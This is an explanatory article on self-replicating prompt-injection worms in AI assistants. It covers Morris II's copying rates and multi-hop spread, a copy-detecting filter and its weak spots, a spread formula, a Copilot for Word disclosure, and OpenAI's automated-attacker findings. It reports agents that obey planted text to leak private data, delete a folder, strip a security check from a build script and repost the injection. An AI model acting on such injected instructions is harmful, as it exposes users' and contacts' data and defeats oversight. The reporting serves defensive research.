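| Trigger | The user asks the assistant to check for new mail | The user asks for a draft, and the software fetches the stored email |
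| Route | The assistant writes to the whole address book | The copy travels in a message the user was sending anyway |
| Payload | None, only a harmless party invitation | A list of private details from the user's other emails |
| Models | text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, with three others in one experiment |
| Measurement | One printed log for each model | 3,000 drafts and a simulated chain of 20 hops |

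Removing the assistant's sending tool would stop the 2023 email from spreading but not Morris II, which only needs the assistant to write text because the user chooses the recipient. The stolen data therefore goes to whoever the user was writing to and never to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues describe the purpose as embarrassing people.

Morris II's weak point is that the user can see the draft. The sample output in the paper opens with a short reply about a gas price, followed by the injection and a numbered list of names, phone numbers and email addresses. Anyone who read it before pressing "send" would notice. The researchers accept this, and add that an attacker could hide the injection with invisible characters but not the list. They still call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term only means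 the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. Morris II would spread most easily where assistants answer mail automatically.

### How often it copied itself

The emails came from a standard research dataset of internal mail from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and gave each a mailbox of 50 received and 50 sent emails, plus the worm. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash draft emails from a subject line, expand short texts into emails, and reply to incoming emails, running each task 1,000 times. They counted a copy only if the draft contained the injection word for word. The measured copying rate is therefore a lower bound, because a slightly altered copy might also work.

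When the software fetched 20 emails per draft, about 20 percent of replies and expanded texts contained both a full copy of the prompt and some private data. The rate was lower for drafts written from a subject line. The researchers conclude from this that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails.

That figure depends heavily on the size of the mailboxes. With 20 emails fetched out of about 100, an email chosen at random would reach the model a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, it would reach the model once in 500 drafts, and the attacker would need text much closer to what the user writes about. The opening of the email also matters. When the software fetched 70 percent of the mailbox, it picked up a worm that began with a description of Enron 77.1 percent of the time, only slightly above the 70 percent expected by chance, and one that began with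 congratulations 19.5 percent of the time.

Another experiment tested the step missing from the 2023 logs, in which a second assistant receives the copy. The researchers put the 20 employees in 50 random orders. In each order, the first employee's assistant drafted an email from input containing the worm, the researchers passed the result to the second employee's assistant, and so on. More than 90 percent of drafts contained the injection and some private data until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many other emails the model was given.

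With ten emails in the input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100 percent throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 percent by the last hop. This is good evidence that the text can survive many rounds of copying. But the researchers placed the worm in the input every time, so they assumed that retrieval always succeeds. The other results show that retrieval is the harder part.

The stolen data was less reliable than the copies. When the team had the worm list only email addresses, 26 percent of them appeared nowhere in the ten emails the model had read. With 100 emails, the share rose to 37 percent. The model had often guessed an address from a person's name.

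All of these models date from 2024. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the email attack on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked.

### A filter that looks for copying

Cohen and colleagues also built a filter called the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so the filter measures the overlap between the draft and each email the model read, using three standard text-similarity scores. A small classifier flags suspicious overlap, and the filter then warns the user. It needs no second LLM, so it is fast and takes little compute.

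On Enron mail with the original injection, the filter caught every worm and flagged 1.5 percent of ordinary drafts. The researchers highlight this result in the abstract and call the filter robust on unfamiliar data, but the results in the appendix are less encouraging.

| What the filter had to judge | Worms caught, normal setting | False alarms, normal setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
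|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, original injection | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New payload: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Different jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's released emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its normal setting, the filter works well against new payloads and jailbreaks, and somewhat less well on Clinton's emails. But it can catch every worm with few false alarms, as promised, under only one of the five changes. Under the other four, a setting strict enough to catch every worm would flag between half and nearly nine tenths of ordinary drafts, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

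The researchers did not test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could tell the model to reword the injection each time, which would reduce the overlap but might also damage the instructions. They therefore say the filter makes an attacker's work harder but does not prevent worms.

### How others received it

Morris II got the attention that the 2023 email demonstration had not. On 4 March 2024 Schneier called it "a natural extension of prompt injection" and added that it was "still neat to see it actually working". He quoted a press interview in which Nassi explained how a reply containing stolen data infects the next mailbox. The worm worked only on software the researchers had written themselves. They avoided real products to avoid releasing a worm, and sent their findings to LangChain, OpenAI and Google.

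The revised paper cites the work of Greshake's group once, as a source on indirect injection, and does not mention its email test. The March abstract called Morris II "the first worm designed to target GenAI ecosystems", but the revised abstract omits the phrase. Greshake's group had designed an email for much the same purpose a year earlier but had not measured copying over many hops, as Cohen and colleagues did.

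### A simple estimate of spread

One formula covers the spread of both the 2023 email and Morris II:

new infections per infected assistant = messages sent × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × chance that the assistant obeys and copies

In a hypothetical example, each infected assistant sends 40 messages before someone cleans it up, 10 percent of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, and a vulnerable assistant follows the prompt and copies it 20 percent of the time. Each infected assistant then infects an average of 40 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8 others. If the attacker starts with 100 infected assistants, they infect 80 more, those infect 64, and those about 51, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 infections in all. The same happens with any average below 1, although an outbreak can last a long time if the average is just below 1.

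If twice as many recipients had a vulnerable assistant, the value would be 1.6, and the 100 infected assistants would lead to 160 new infections, then 256, and about 11,000 in the tenth round. Growth would eventually slow because more of the messages would reach assistants that were already infected.

The 2023 email goes to the whole address book at once, which is fast but easy to notice. Morris II spreads only when the user writes to someone, but the stored email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it, so the number of messages carrying the prompt keeps growing. Many of those messages go to the same few colleagues, so the number of people reached grows more slowly.

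The last factor has probably fallen for the newest models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the average success rate of indirect injections was between 2.94 and 3.77 percent on three versions of GPT-5.6. At 4 percent, with one recipient in ten vulnerable, an infected assistant would have to send more than 250 messages for the worm to grow. But OpenAI's tests counted successful attacks of any kind, and making an assistant copy an injection may be easier or harder than the average attack. A few injections could also work nearly every time despite the low average, and a worm's author would choose one of those.

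### Spread through Word documents

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, on his blog En Klype Salt, that self-replicating prompts hidden in documents could spread through Microsoft's widely used Copilot for Word. When a user gives Copilot a document containing hidden instructions as source material for a new one, Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request, change the new document accordingly, and copy the instructions into it.

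Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis and uses it to draft a financial report. Copilot alters the company's own figures and hides the instructions in the report. A colleague later uses that report as a source for another, and the same thing happens, even though the colleague never saw the original analysis. This worm would spread slowly because it moves only when someone reuses a document. But people have less reason to distrust a report from a colleague than an email from a stranger.

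Måløy reported the problem on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A first fix went live in early April. On 9 April he verified that it stopped his original wording, but the same day he got the attack working again with a different task. In July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published, 144 days after his first report, so he described the mechanism but withheld the prompts.

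### OpenAI's findings in simulation

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The finding came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's newer automated attacker, which works much like the one the company used against the Atlas agent.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI's description of the method. In June, while preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the attacking model the extra goal of writing injections that would make the target repeat them somewhere others could read them. OpenAI therefore supplied the idea of replication to the attacker, and learned that an automated attacker can find injections that meet this goal.

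In the email case, a user asked the assistant to answer a personal trainer's message and arrange a session. The message asked for the reply to be in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, giving a clerical reason for the quotation. The assistant did both. The request for Spanish stood in for a payload, and quoting the email copied the injection into the reply. Unlike the 2023 email, this one claimed no special authority and didn't mention the address book. People often quote earlier messages in replies, so a filter that looks for copying would have trouble telling this reply from normal mail. However, the reply went back to the address the injection came from, so the injection would reach someone new only if other people were on the thread or someone forwarded it.

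*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more harmful cases. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A fake note about its earlier work led another agent to remove a security check from a software build script. On the workplace chat service Slack, a trail of messages drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

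The email and file attacks worked on research models built on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. Cross notes that each published example shows one agent making a copy, but not a second agent acting on it. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tool calls. It has added self-replication to the goals GPT-Red trains on, and expects future models to resist such injections better because their training will have included them.

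### Worms among autonomous agents

Email assistants mostly handle text, but coding agents can also change files and run programs. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spreads among AI coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers share code and its history. The repository stores the injection and carries it to the next victim, as the mailbox does for Morris II. The survey also divides attacks into stages, from gaining access to doing damage, and finds that worms cover more stages than any other kind of attack it lists. Two of the three worms reached five stages, though three is a very small sample. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines worms that spread between different agent platforms in controlled research environments.

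*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a different kind of AI worm, one that uses an LLM to break into computers. The prototype ran in a contained virtual network and worked out a new attack for each machine. It is software that carries its own model, while a self-replicating prompt is only text and depends on the victim's assistant to act on it.

### Evidence from real use

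Some attacks on real assistants have come close to a worm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports that an email could make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject line of another email to an outside server. The paper also describes a worm, which the researchers did not run, that would collect the victim's contacts in the same way and send each of them a new email with the same injection. The attacker's server would send the copies, so the model would not have to reproduce the injection and could not garble it. However, the attacker would have to keep the server running, and defenders could block it.

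OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had no sign of self-replicating injections in real security incidents. A month earlier, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* had described Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email, and Miessler was still writing about the first outbreak as a future event. The Word attack comes closest to real use because it ran on a product that offices already have, but the spread Måløy reported took place in his own tests.
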